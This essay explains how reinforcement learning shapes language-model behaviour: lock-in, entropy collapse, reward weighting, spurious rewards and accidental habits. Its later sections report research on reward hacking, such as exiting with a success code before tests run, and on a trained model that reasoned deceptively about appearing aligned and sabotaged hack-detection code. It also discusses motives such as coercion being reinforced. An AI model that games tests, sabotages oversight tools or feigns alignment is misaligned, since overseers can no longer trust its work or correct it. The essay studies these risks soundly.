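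At the example's starting success rate of 33 per cent, about 96 per cent of groups contain both successes and failures. When the success rate reaches 99 per cent, fewer than 8 per cent of groups contain both, and training on that equation nearly stops.

The more immediate problem for method B is that it is rarely sampled. At the start, about 78 per cent of groups of eight (0.97⁸) contain no B. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so in the simple policy a group without B leaves B's score unchanged, while any successful A in the group raises A's score. GRPO does not penalise B for being unusual, since a B that succeeds gets the same advantage as a successful A.

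Later training doesn't bring B back either, because once A solves the equation almost every time, most groups consist entirely of successes and produce no update. Suppose the developer then moves to harder equations where only substitution works. If the model still substitutes in 0.8 per cent of attempts, about 6 per cent of groups will contain a substitution, compared with 22 per cent before training. If training had followed the exact natural gradient, the model would substitute in 9 per cent of attempts, and 53 per cent of groups would contain a substitution.

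### Proofs about single choices

A and B are both good methods, so losing B does no harm until a problem requires it. Lock-in, where a policy settles on one action and stops trying others, does more damage when that action is a poor one. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied how this can happen in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options, called arms, and each arm gives a fixed reward.

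One of their problems has an arm with a reward of 1 and an arm with a reward of 0. The agent learns by the natural gradient, updating after each sample. The update to the chosen arm's score is proportional to (r − b)/π(a), where r is the reward, π(a) is the probability of choosing that arm, and b is a baseline that developers subtract from the reward to make the updates less noisy. A baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen arm changes individual updates but not their average.

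With a baseline of −1, however, the worthless arm counts as 0 − (−1) = 1, so choosing it makes the agent more likely to choose it again. If the agent starts with no preference and takes steps of size 1, one bad choice cuts the probability of the good arm from 0.5 to 0.12, a second cuts it to 0.04 and a third to 0.015. The agent has about a 41 per cent chance of never trying the good arm, however long it continues. Chung and colleagues proved that this chance is above zero for any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size. They also ran 100 simulations of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, again with a baseline of −1. The agent ended on the worthless arm in 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest.

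Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 solves this problem, because choosing the good arm then raises its probability and choosing the worthless arm lowers its probability. But with three arms paying 1, 0.7 and 0, even the baseline that makes the updates least noisy can leave the agent stuck on the second-best arm. That baseline can fall below 0.7, and then each choice of the second-best arm makes the agent more likely to choose it again. When Chung and colleagues used the policy's current average reward as the baseline, the agent reached the best arm in all 15 runs they plotted. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later showed that this baseline can ensure convergence to the best policy, and attributed the benefit to less aggressive updates more than to lower noise. GRPO's group mean estimates the same average reward.

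Mei and colleagues compared the ordinary and natural gradients when each learns from sampled actions without a baseline. The ordinary softmax gradient reaches the best action with a probability that approaches one. The natural gradient seemed more favorable to B when averaged over all possible samples, but it can lock onto any action. It divides by the probability of the chosen action, so a single B in the equation example would raise B's score by 33 times the step size, while a single A would raise A's by only about 3 times the step size. The average updates are equal, but a run of early draws can determine which action wins before the updates balance out. Mei and colleagues also proved that, without outside information about which action is best, no method that is certain to find it can converge faster than at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

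These proofs cover a single repeated choice with noise-free rewards and a separate score for each action. The reassuring result for the ordinary gradient is also a weak guide to how long the agent will take. Even with exact gradients, the policy's average reward after t steps is only guaranteed to be within 5/(c²t) of the best possible, where c is the lowest probability that the best action has during training. If c is 0.001, this bound drops below 0.01 only after 500 million steps. Actual training may be much faster, but a policy that would eventually recover can still look permanently stuck when the developer's budget runs out.

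### The primacy bias in deep reinforcement learning

An agent can also fail to change when it already has good evidence. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues found this in neural networks that learn to play Atari games and control simulated bodies (*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). These agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they train on repeatedly. The earliest experiences stay in the buffer longest, so the network trains on them most.

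In an extreme test, Nikishin and colleagues let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those points alone. They then resumed normal training, but the agent had not recovered after almost a million more interactions. A milder version, with nine updates per simulation step, also produced an agent that performed poorly.

They then gave the poorly performing agent's stored experience to a new agent with freshly initialised networks, which improved rapidly and approached the best performance on the task. The experience was good enough to learn from, but the old networks had lost the ability to use it. The bandit agent fails for a different reason, which is that it never collects evidence about the better arm.

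Periodically resetting part of the network while keeping the buffer improved performance. On a set of 26 Atari games, resetting only the last layer raised an agent's average score (the mean of the middle half of results) from 0.380 to 0.478. On the simulated bodies, resets raised the averages of two other algorithms from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762. Resets made no real difference on a running task that the agent already learned reliably. Emptying the buffer at each reset seriously hurt performance because the agent then had nothing to relearn from.

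Nikishin and colleagues explained the effect as overfitting to early data. According to the 2024 survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later researchers have moved towards causes they can measure inside the network, such as neurons that stop responding and weights that grow too large. These experiments did not involve language models, and the cure doesn't transfer easily to on-policy training, which discards old rollouts and so has no buffer to relearn from.

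### Entropy collapse in language models

The main evidence of narrowing in language models comes from measurements of entropy. For a single choice, entropy is

H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a),

which is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. In the equation example it starts at 0.73 and falls to 0.10 by the time the model solves 99 per cent of attempts, or to 0.36 if the ratio of A to B stays fixed. For a language model, researchers usually compute the entropy of each next-token choice and average it over many responses.

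Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They used no bonus or penalty to maintain entropy, and in every run it dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in test performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800 the figures were 94 and 93 per cent, so the last two-thirds of training added little to performance.

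Cui and colleagues found that performance R and entropy H followed the curve R = b − a exp(H). The constants a and b depended on the model and the training data, but not on which of three algorithms they used. For the Qwen2.5 family, they fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted performance 200 steps later with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. The curve gives a performance ceiling of b − a, reached when entropy is zero.

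They explain the fall with arithmetic similar to that for A and B. Entropy falls when the actions with high advantages are mostly those that are already likely, and it rises when a rare action turns out to have a high advantage. A success with B would therefore raise entropy, but successes with A are far more frequent. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the relation between probability and advantage stayed positive throughout training and closely tracked the fall in entropy. It was stronger on easy questions, where the model's most likely answers were usually right.

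The curve alone does not show that low entropy causes the plateau. A model that has learned to answer the easy questions correctly will also be more certain about them, so accuracy and certainty could level off together. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, since researchers using other models or off-policy data have seen different patterns.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy falls faster on prompts from the training domain than on others. It also links severe entropy collapse to poor calibration, meaning that the model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right. If a poorly calibrated model gives the same answer in all eight of its attempts, the agreement may be weak evidence that the answer is correct.

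### Entropy bonuses and penalties for leaving the base model

One remedy is to add entropy to the objective, so that training maximises the average reward plus α × H. Reinforcement learning has long used entropy bonuses, and Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, credit them with lowering the risk that a policy settles on a poor action. The best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/α). A and B earn the same reward, so they would end up equally likely, whatever their starting probabilities.

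However, the bonus also rewards variety among failures, and a language model can fail in a vast number of ways. Suppose the two right responses, A and B, compete with a million wrong ones. At α = 0.05, the best policy under the objective is right 99.9 per cent of the time. At α = 0.1, it is right only about 4 per cent of the time, because the million wrong responses together outweigh the two right ones.

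Cui and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in practice, although they applied the bonus to tokens instead of whole responses, so the coefficients are not comparable. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but the resulting model was no better than the alternatives.

A second remedy penalises the policy for moving away from the base model, with the distance usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their action probabilities. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β), where π₀ is the base model. This keeps A and B at 10 to 1, and at β = 0.2 it would still let the success rate rise from 33 to about 99 per cent. However, the penalty would also hold back rarer methods. If the base model uses the only correct method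 for a problem once in 100,000 attempts, that method could never rise above about 0.15 per cent at this β. When Cui and colleagues tried the penalty, entropy stayed stable but performance got worse.

More selective methods did better. Cui and colleagues found that a few tokens cause most of the fall in entropy. In the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the top 0.02 per cent of tokens scored 5.65 on their measure of this effect, against an average of 0.003. Their KL-Cov method penalises changes only to such tokens, at most 0.2 per cent of the total. It raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 38.6 to 40.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 21.8 to 36.8.

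These gains are stronger evidence than the fitted curve because the experiment changed entropy directly, and they suggest that loss of variety holds training back. But the plain bonus also kept entropy up and did not help, so total randomness cannot be what matters. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) supports this. It measured higher entropy at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and where a model checks or corrects its own work. Its method adds a limited entropy term to the advantage, which gives uncertain tokens more weight without rewarding randomness for its own sake.

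### Objectives that give rare successes more weight

Developers can also change how much each problem contributes to training. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the model's average success rate over all problems, so raising the rate on one problem from 0.01 to 0.02 counts the same as raising it on another from 0.50 to 0.51. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the average natural logarithm of the success rate instead, so that doubling the rate on a problem counts the same at any starting level.

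The logarithm connects directly to repeated attempts. It can be written as

ln p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

and (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. Maximising ln p therefore improves pass@1, half of pass@2, a third of pass@3 and so on, all at once. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. With N attempts per problem, the method (MaxRL for short) can include roughly the first N terms, so extra attempts bring the objective itself closer to ln p.

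In practice, the change to the program is a single line. MaxRL divides (r − group mean) by the group mean, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A lone success in eight attempts gets an advantage of 7 instead of 2.65, and each of seven successes gets 0.14 instead of 0.38. Another option, pass@k training, maximises the chance of at least one success in k attempts for a single chosen k. All of these objectives multiply the ordinary gradient on a problem by a weight that depends only on p:

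| Success rate p | Ordinary | GRPO | Pass@16 | MaxRL, first 16 terms | Full ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 0.0005 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | nearly 0 | 1 | 1 |

Pass@16 training gives almost no weight to a problem that the model solves half the time, since sixteen attempts would nearly always include a success. That suits a developer who can check many answers and keep the right one, but it does little for a user who wants one reliable answer. GRPO gives equal weight to problems that the model solves 99 per cent of the time and problems that it solves 1 per cent of the time, which may be one reason it narrows policies when the training set contains many easy questions.

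None of these weights helps B against A on the same equation. Each weight multiplies both updates equally, so A's score still rises ten times as fast as B's, and in the simple policy the two probabilities follow the same path as they would without the weight, but at a different speed. The benefit comes from differences between problems. If only substitution works on some harder equation, the model will rarely solve it, and MaxRL gives those few successes much more influence over the shared parameters.

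*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports tests from small mazes to language models with 4 billion parameters. In the mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat RLOO, a method close to ordinary policy gradients, with 128 attempts. A small language model trained for 50 passes over a fixed set of school mathematics problems improved more slowly at first with MaxRL than with GRPO or RLOO. But MaxRL overtook both after about 30 passes and kept much more of the model's success over many attempts. With two larger models on four mathematics tests, MaxRL had higher success over many attempts than both the base model and GRPO in seven of eight comparisons, and its single-attempt accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better.

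MaxRL is somewhat slower early in training, and it needs many attempts per problem to come close to the full logarithm. It also works only with rewards of 0 or 1. When every attempt at a problem fails, MaxRL gives the model no more to learn from than GRPO does.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward depends only on the final answer, while a dense reward also gives partial credit. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) compared the two on a task where they could measure the starting probability directly. The model had to produce a film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. The sparse reward required the exact words, with a deduction for extra text. The dense reward depended on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the quotation. The quotation has 68 characters,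 so a response of the same length with 17 wrong characters would earn 0.75, and one with 34 wrong would earn 0.5. Attempts in a group can therefore earn usefully different rewards even if none is exactly right.

| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
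| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under sparse reward, the model that started at 3.5 per cent made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quotation almost perfectly. If attempts came in groups of eight, about a quarter of its first groups would have contained a success, compared with 4 per cent for the model that started at 0.5 per cent. Clay and colleagues say the model that started lower failed entirely under sparse reward, and its training curve stays flat at zero. But it scored 10.0 per cent in their final evaluation, so it may have made slow progress. With partial credit, it reached nearly 50 per cent.

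The researchers repeated the comparison on one AIME problem, which is to count the pairs of integers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. A 7-billion-parameter model solved it in 3.9 per cent of attempts before training, 10.2 per cent after training with sparse reward and 92.2 per cent after training with dense reward. For the dense reward, a larger language model checked each response for five intermediate steps and gave more credit for the later ones.

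Clay and colleagues conclude that a good enough dense reward can teach behaviours that the base model almost never produces. The results support this for behaviours that the base model produces at least a few tenths of a per cent of the time. Models that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training never produced it after training, with either reward. The AIME result comes from training and testing on a single problem, so it doesn't show that the model got better at algebra in general.

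Partial credit can leave a model stuck on an answer that is nearly right. Clay and colleagues had also trained a version of the model to avoid the correct AIME answer, 117. Under dense reward its average score rose to about 0.6, but it never answered 117. Their scoring gives exactly 0.6 to the answer 118, which comes from counting the pair (0, 0) twice, so the model may have settled on that answer. Something similar may have happened with the quotation. A Qwen3-1.7B model that had already practised the quotation ended up reproducing it less exactly under dense reward than under sparse reward, probably because a close copy earns almost full marks.

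Someone also has to know in advance which intermediate steps deserve credit. For the AIME problem, Clay and colleagues could list them because they had the solution. For broader use, developers train process reward models, which score each step of a response. Yang and colleagues describe one large effort in which people labelled the steps by hand, as well as cheaper methods that estimate a step's value from how often attempts succeed after it. These estimates are often worse than human labels. A model can also collect partial credit by repeating easy early steps, so Clay and colleagues had to subtract 0.3 from the reward for responses that kept repeating steps without reaching the answer.

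## How accidental behaviours become habits

When a developer scores only the final answer, a success makes the model more likely to repeat everything it wrote on the way there, including parts that made no difference. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions earned a reward. Many accidental behaviours disappear over repeated attempts, but some become habits.

### One useful step in four

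Suppose a model correctly solves 3(x + 4) = 2x + 19. In its response, it restates the equation, expands the bracket, draws a table of values that it never uses, and calls the result neat. Of these four steps, only the expansion affects the answer. But GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so training on this successful response makes all four steps more likely.

Averaging over many attempts removes some of the undeserved credit. Suppose the model expands the bracket correctly in half of its attempts and, independently, draws the table in half. In a group of eight attempts, four succeed and receive an advantage of +1 each, and four fail and receive −1 each. The expansion appears in every success and no failure, so its total is +4. The table's total is +1 for each success that contains it and −1 for each failure that does. This total is exactly zero in only 27 per cent of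 such groups, but otherwise it is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the totals from different groups partly cancel. After 100 groups, ignoring changes in the policy along the way, the expansion has +400 and the table usually has between −28 and +28. After only ten groups, the expansion has +40 and the table usually has between −9 and +9, so chance has a larger relative effect in a short run.

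Averaging does not help if the table and success are correlated for some other reason. The model might draw a table mainly when it is already likely to succeed, so that tables appear in 70 per cent of successes and 40 per cent of failures. The table then gains 1.2 per group on average, or about +120 after 100 groups, and the total keeps growing with further training. Averaging also does not remove a step that the model takes every time. If the model always calls the result neat, the remark gets four pluses and four minuses in each group, so training neither strengthens nor removes it.

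The training algorithm itself can also cause accidental habits. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a common form of the GRPO objective, which divides each response's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so long-winded wrong answers can become more common without earning a reward.

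### Pigeons fed on a timer

Skinner described an extreme case of misplaced credit in 1948. He put hungry pigeons in a cage where food appeared at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight developed a distinct routine. One turned anticlockwise around the cage between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner proposed that each bird happened to be doing something when the food arrived and so did it more often, which made the next feeding more likely to coincide with the same movement. He compared the result to human superstition.

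In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag published a repeat of the experiment in which they recorded what the birds did throughout each interval. The birds' behaviour varied early in the interval, but nearly all of them pecked as the next feeding approached. If the habits had come from chance coincidences, they should have differed from bird to bird. Early in training, the birds usually had their heads in the food opening when the food came, but pecking later replaced this. If food simply strengthened whatever came just before it, the birds should have kept putting their heads in the opening.

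Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that regular feeding brings out behaviour that pigeons already tend to show when they expect food. On their account, reward selects among behaviours that other processes supply. Skinner described his birds only briefly, so it is hard to tell how many of their routines occurred early in the interval between feedings. Accidental reinforcement may still explain some of these routines, but a strange habit that appears under an uninformative reward does not by itself prove that accidental reinforcement caused it.

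### Dopamine after a chosen movement

*Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment* (Tang, Paixao and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment that tracked the spread of credit directly in mice. The researchers fitted the mice with wireless motion sensors and used software to sort each animal's spontaneous movements into about 34 actions. They chose one target action per mouse. Whenever the mouse performed it, a laser activated neurons in its midbrain that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. The release was similar to the one that sugar causes in a hungry mouse. The neurons responded to the laser in fifteen mice but not in the ten controls.

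The target action became measurably more frequent after 10 to 15 stimulations. Similar actions also became more frequent at first, while the least similar ones became less frequent. With more stimulations, many of the moderately similar actions dropped back, though the closest matches mostly stayed above their starting frequency. By the end, the target was the most frequent action. Misclassification can't explain the early rise in similar actions, since the software triggered the laser for the wrong action only about once in 98,000 times.

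Timing mattered as well as similarity. Movement sequences that usually occurred in the 1.2 seconds before the laser, or while it was on, became more frequent early in training, but those that usually came afterwards did not. The mice were therefore crediting movements that merely happened to come first, much as Skinner supposed, though further pairings corrected most of these errors. Tang and colleagues broke the link between action and reward by delivering the laser at random times, at the same average rate, and restored it by resuming the pairing.

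In another version of the experiment, mice had to perform two actions in order, with any delay and any other movements allowed in between. Fourteen of the fifteen mice eventually learned the sequence. Mice whose two actions were naturally far apart in time took longer, and they refined the second action before the first. They tended to improve suddenly once the typical gap fell below two to four seconds. GRPO has no comparable window, because the first token of a very long response gets the same advantage as the last. It can therefore credit an early step immediately, but it also credits everything in between.

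The researchers caution that the exact time window may differ in other settings, because a mouse in an empty box has a limited range of behaviour and the laser is not identical to a natural reward.

### Training a language model on random rewards

The nearest equivalent of Skinner's timer for a language model is a reward that doesn't depend on the answer. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra mathematical pretraining, with several such rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It scored 49.4 per cent before this training.

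| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer among 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The base model's most common answer, using only questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards worked almost as well as correct ones, even when the chance of a reward was set anywhere from 0.1 to 70 per cent. But the results depended on the model family. General-purpose Qwen models also improved with wrong labels, while OLMo and Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse without an informative reward.

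Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. The model wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for answers without it. (One of their tables gives 35.0 for the second figure, but 28.0 fits the overall score.) Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6 per cent. On average across several rewards, 58 per cent of the gain came from problems on which the model had switched to code.

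Interventions support this explanation. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4. Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92 per cent of its answers before training but did better without it, and most of its gain from training came from using code less.

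Code cannot be the whole explanation. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had used code in every answer, with the 60.9 per cent accuracy its code answers originally had, it would have gained only 11.5 points. When answers containing code received no reward, the format reward no longer helped, but the wrong labels still raised MATH-500 scores as much as before. Shao and colleagues suggest that training may also have reduced bad habits such as repetition.

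Why random rewards should favour any habit is less obvious. If correct answers outnumber wrong ones among the rewarded responses, they do so equally among the penalised ones, and GRPO's advantages average to zero. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping breaks this balance. GRPO often makes several updates from the same rollouts, and clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction, often a fifth.

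A token with a starting probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. One that starts at 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit never restricts it. If its probability drops below 0.72, clipping blocks further penalties but still lets rewards raise it. Random rewards and penalties therefore tend to preserve what the model already does often, at the expense of what it does rarely. In a 650-step test, the run with clipping gained accuracy and used more code, and the runs without it did not match these increases. However, repeated runs without clipping, started from different random seeds, could improve or get worse by chance.

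### Disputes over the random-reward gains

Some of the improvement may appear only because the starting point was measured poorly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared several papers' starting scores with official or standardised results and found that many papers had under-reported them. Better prompts and sampling settings could have produced some of the gains without any training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format lowers the base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model gets without the format. That part of the gain would still help a user who needs the format, but it doesn't extend the mathematics the model can do.

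Wu and colleagues also suspected that Qwen had memorised the test. Given only the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 per cent. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly. The researchers then trained it on freshly generated arithmetic, where only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that such rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

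The original results fit this explanation fairly well. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination account because its training questions came from sources absent from Qwen's listed training data. However, memorised test questions can inflate a score even if the training questions are new, so this does not fully rule out contamination. The paper also disputes the clipping account and proposes that random rewards harm stronger models less because those models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of unreliable reward signals, the studies differ too much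 in prompts, clipping and models to settle the question.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) tested whether the strength of the rollouts is enough to explain the gains. The researchers took two versions of an OLMo model from successive stages of training, before any reinforcement learning. The earlier version scored 2.5 per cent on synthetic arithmetic problems and the later one 13.5 per cent. They collected a set of responses from each version, then trained both versions on each set with identical random rewards, 16 times per set. The later version gained more on both sets. On the earlier version's responses, it gained an average of 4.5 points, against 0.6 for the earlier version. On its own responses, it gained 13.7, against 2.9.

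Since the responses and rewards were the same, something in the starting weights must account for the difference. But luck strongly affected the averages. With responses from the earlier version, one run of the later version reached 80.0 per cent and accounts for more than nine-tenths of the average gain. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. With its own responses, the later version improved more consistently across runs, and its average gain is still nearly 12 points without its best run.

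In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs improved from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23 per cent. So a prompt can bring out useful behaviour that training then strengthens by chance, even when there is no problem to solve. However, picking the best of 32 runs by test score uses the correct answers, even if the rewards did not.

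The gains on synthetic problems suggest that memorisation is not the whole explanation, though Qwen's results on MATH-500 remain suspect. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues say that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. Like the pecking pigeons, the models mostly did more of what they already tended to do.

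### A verbal habit at OpenAI

A real reward usually carries information, but some of it can be about behaviour the developer never meant to encourage. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Mentions of these creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This setting produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

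OpenAI compared training responses that used creature words, such as "goblin", with responses to the same tasks that did not. A reward designed to encourage the nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Averaging would not remove this habit, because the reward itself favoured the words. The developers had wanted to encourage playful language and had not noticed this bias.

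The habit also spread beyond the setting where it earned reward. As mentions rose in training samples with the nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which later fine-tuning reused responses that contained the words. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

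The comparison of rewards is good evidence for where the habit began. The evidence for how it spread is weaker, because either shared weights or reused data could have spread it. OpenAI did not report retraining the same model without the reward or without the reused responses, which would have distinguished between these explanations.

### Discovering a reward hack

Like a good method, a reward hack has to occur before training can strengthen it. A model trained to write code might make its program exit with a success code before any test has run. *Checking the Checkers* describes work in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after the researchers had primed it to hack, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

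A hack's rarity gives only limited protection when a training run includes millions of attempts. Training also reinforces a hack most strongly on tasks that the model can't solve honestly. If one attempt in a group of eight cheats successfully and the others fail, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. On an easier task, where six of the others succeed honestly and one fails, the cheating attempt would get only +0.38. Making tasks harder without making the tests more secure can therefore cause the model to learn hacks faster.

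In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers taught a pretrained model about several hacks so that it would not have to discover them itself. They did this mostly by training it further on synthetic documents that described the hacks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own production training, chosen because these hacks worked on them. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its behaviour worsened on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks.

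About half of the model's responses to simple questions about its goals contained deceptive reasoning about appearing aligned. When the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks, so a developer who tested it only in conversation could have missed the problem.

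The timing suggests that learning to cheat, and not just reading about cheating, caused the wider change. But the researchers supplied knowledge of the hacks and chose vulnerable tasks, so the experiment is evidence about what can happen after a model discovers these hacks and doesn't measure how often a model would discover them by itself.

### Inoculation prompting

The same study tested a remedy called inoculation prompting. The developer tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this setting, then removes the instruction when the model goes into use. Adding one line that presented hacking as acceptable cut the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still hacked in more than 99 per cent of cases in training.

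One explanation is that the line changes what the model learns about itself when it cheats. Reward strengthens whatever in the network produced the action. If the instructions forbid cheating or don't mention it, a successful hack strengthens whatever represents a deceptive or rule-breaking character. If they permit it, an obedient assistant could write the same program, so the same reward can strengthen the obedient character instead.

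The remedy doesn't stop the hacking, and it leaves at least a tenth of the wider misalignment. Developers also have to anticipate which kind of behaviour needs permission. An instruction broad enough to cover unknown hacks may encourage the model to look for them and so find them sooner. If training ties bad conduct to the instruction, it might also tie useful skills to it, so that the model programs less well once the instruction is removed. Developers would need to test for both effects, since they want the model to keep the skills without the cheating.

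### Motives as a second thing to explore

Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) generalise from such cases in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*. They argue that a model in training explores different motives at the same time as different behaviours. They use "motives" to mean high-level patterns inside the network that help produce its behaviour across many situations, without claiming that the model feels anything.

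They start from the fact that several motives can lead to the same rewarded action. In a negotiation game, a model might close the same deal through cooperation, flattery or quiet coercion. If the reward depends only on the deal, it cannot favour one of these over another. Training then strengthens whichever motive was active in the successful attempts, as it did with the unused table of values. The difference may show only later, when cooperation and coercion call for different actions.

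Riché and colleagues see this as an opportunity as well as a danger. If a developer forbids a high-reward action, training keeps rewarding the model for getting around the ban. If the developer instead encourages a good motive for an action that already earns full reward, training puts less pressure on the model to lose that motive. Inoculation prompting is an example, because the model still hacks and is still rewarded for it, but in a different context. They also warn that a sufficiently capable model might steer its own exploration to preserve certain motives, by producing successful attempts that express them.

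Motives are less free to vary if the developer rewards the model's reasoning as well as its results, but the model may then simply learn to write more presentable reasoning. Training may also reward some motives more than others. If flattery closes slightly more deals than cooperation, a long training run will favour it, however carefully the developer set the starting point. Very heavy reinforcement learning could also replace the human-like characters that the model learned from its pretraining text, leaving nothing that resembles a motive in this sense.

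Riché and colleagues accept that the evidence is only suggestive. Inoculation changes the prompt, which can affect both the model's motives and which actions it tries, and no existing experiment cleanly separates the two effects.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had made a related argument in 2022 against the assumption that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. He argued that reward strengthens the agent's computations that came before it, and these need not include any thought of reward. The equation-solving model could become excellent at algebra without representing the checking program.

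*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment that gives a simple example. An agent in a game was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right, and neither the coin nor the reward became its goal. Every successful attempt had included running right, so averaging over attempts could not show that this behaviour was accidental.

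Critics replied that a capable model will understand how its developers score it. Where the scoring is flawed, doing whatever earns reward will score higher than doing the task, so training should favour it over time. Defenders of Turner's view can answer that training cannot strengthen reward-directed reasoning until the model tries it, and that by then the model may already have settled goals of another kind. But the need for exploration gives only limited protection against reward-seeking, because a model that attends to the reward has another chance to do better each time the rewarded behaviour differs from the task.

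Other critics said the point was not new, since earlier work had already separated what a training algorithm optimises from what the resulting policy pursues. They also questioned how widely the point applies. Some agents choose their actions using an explicit prediction of reward, and for them being shaped by reward is much closer to pursuing it.

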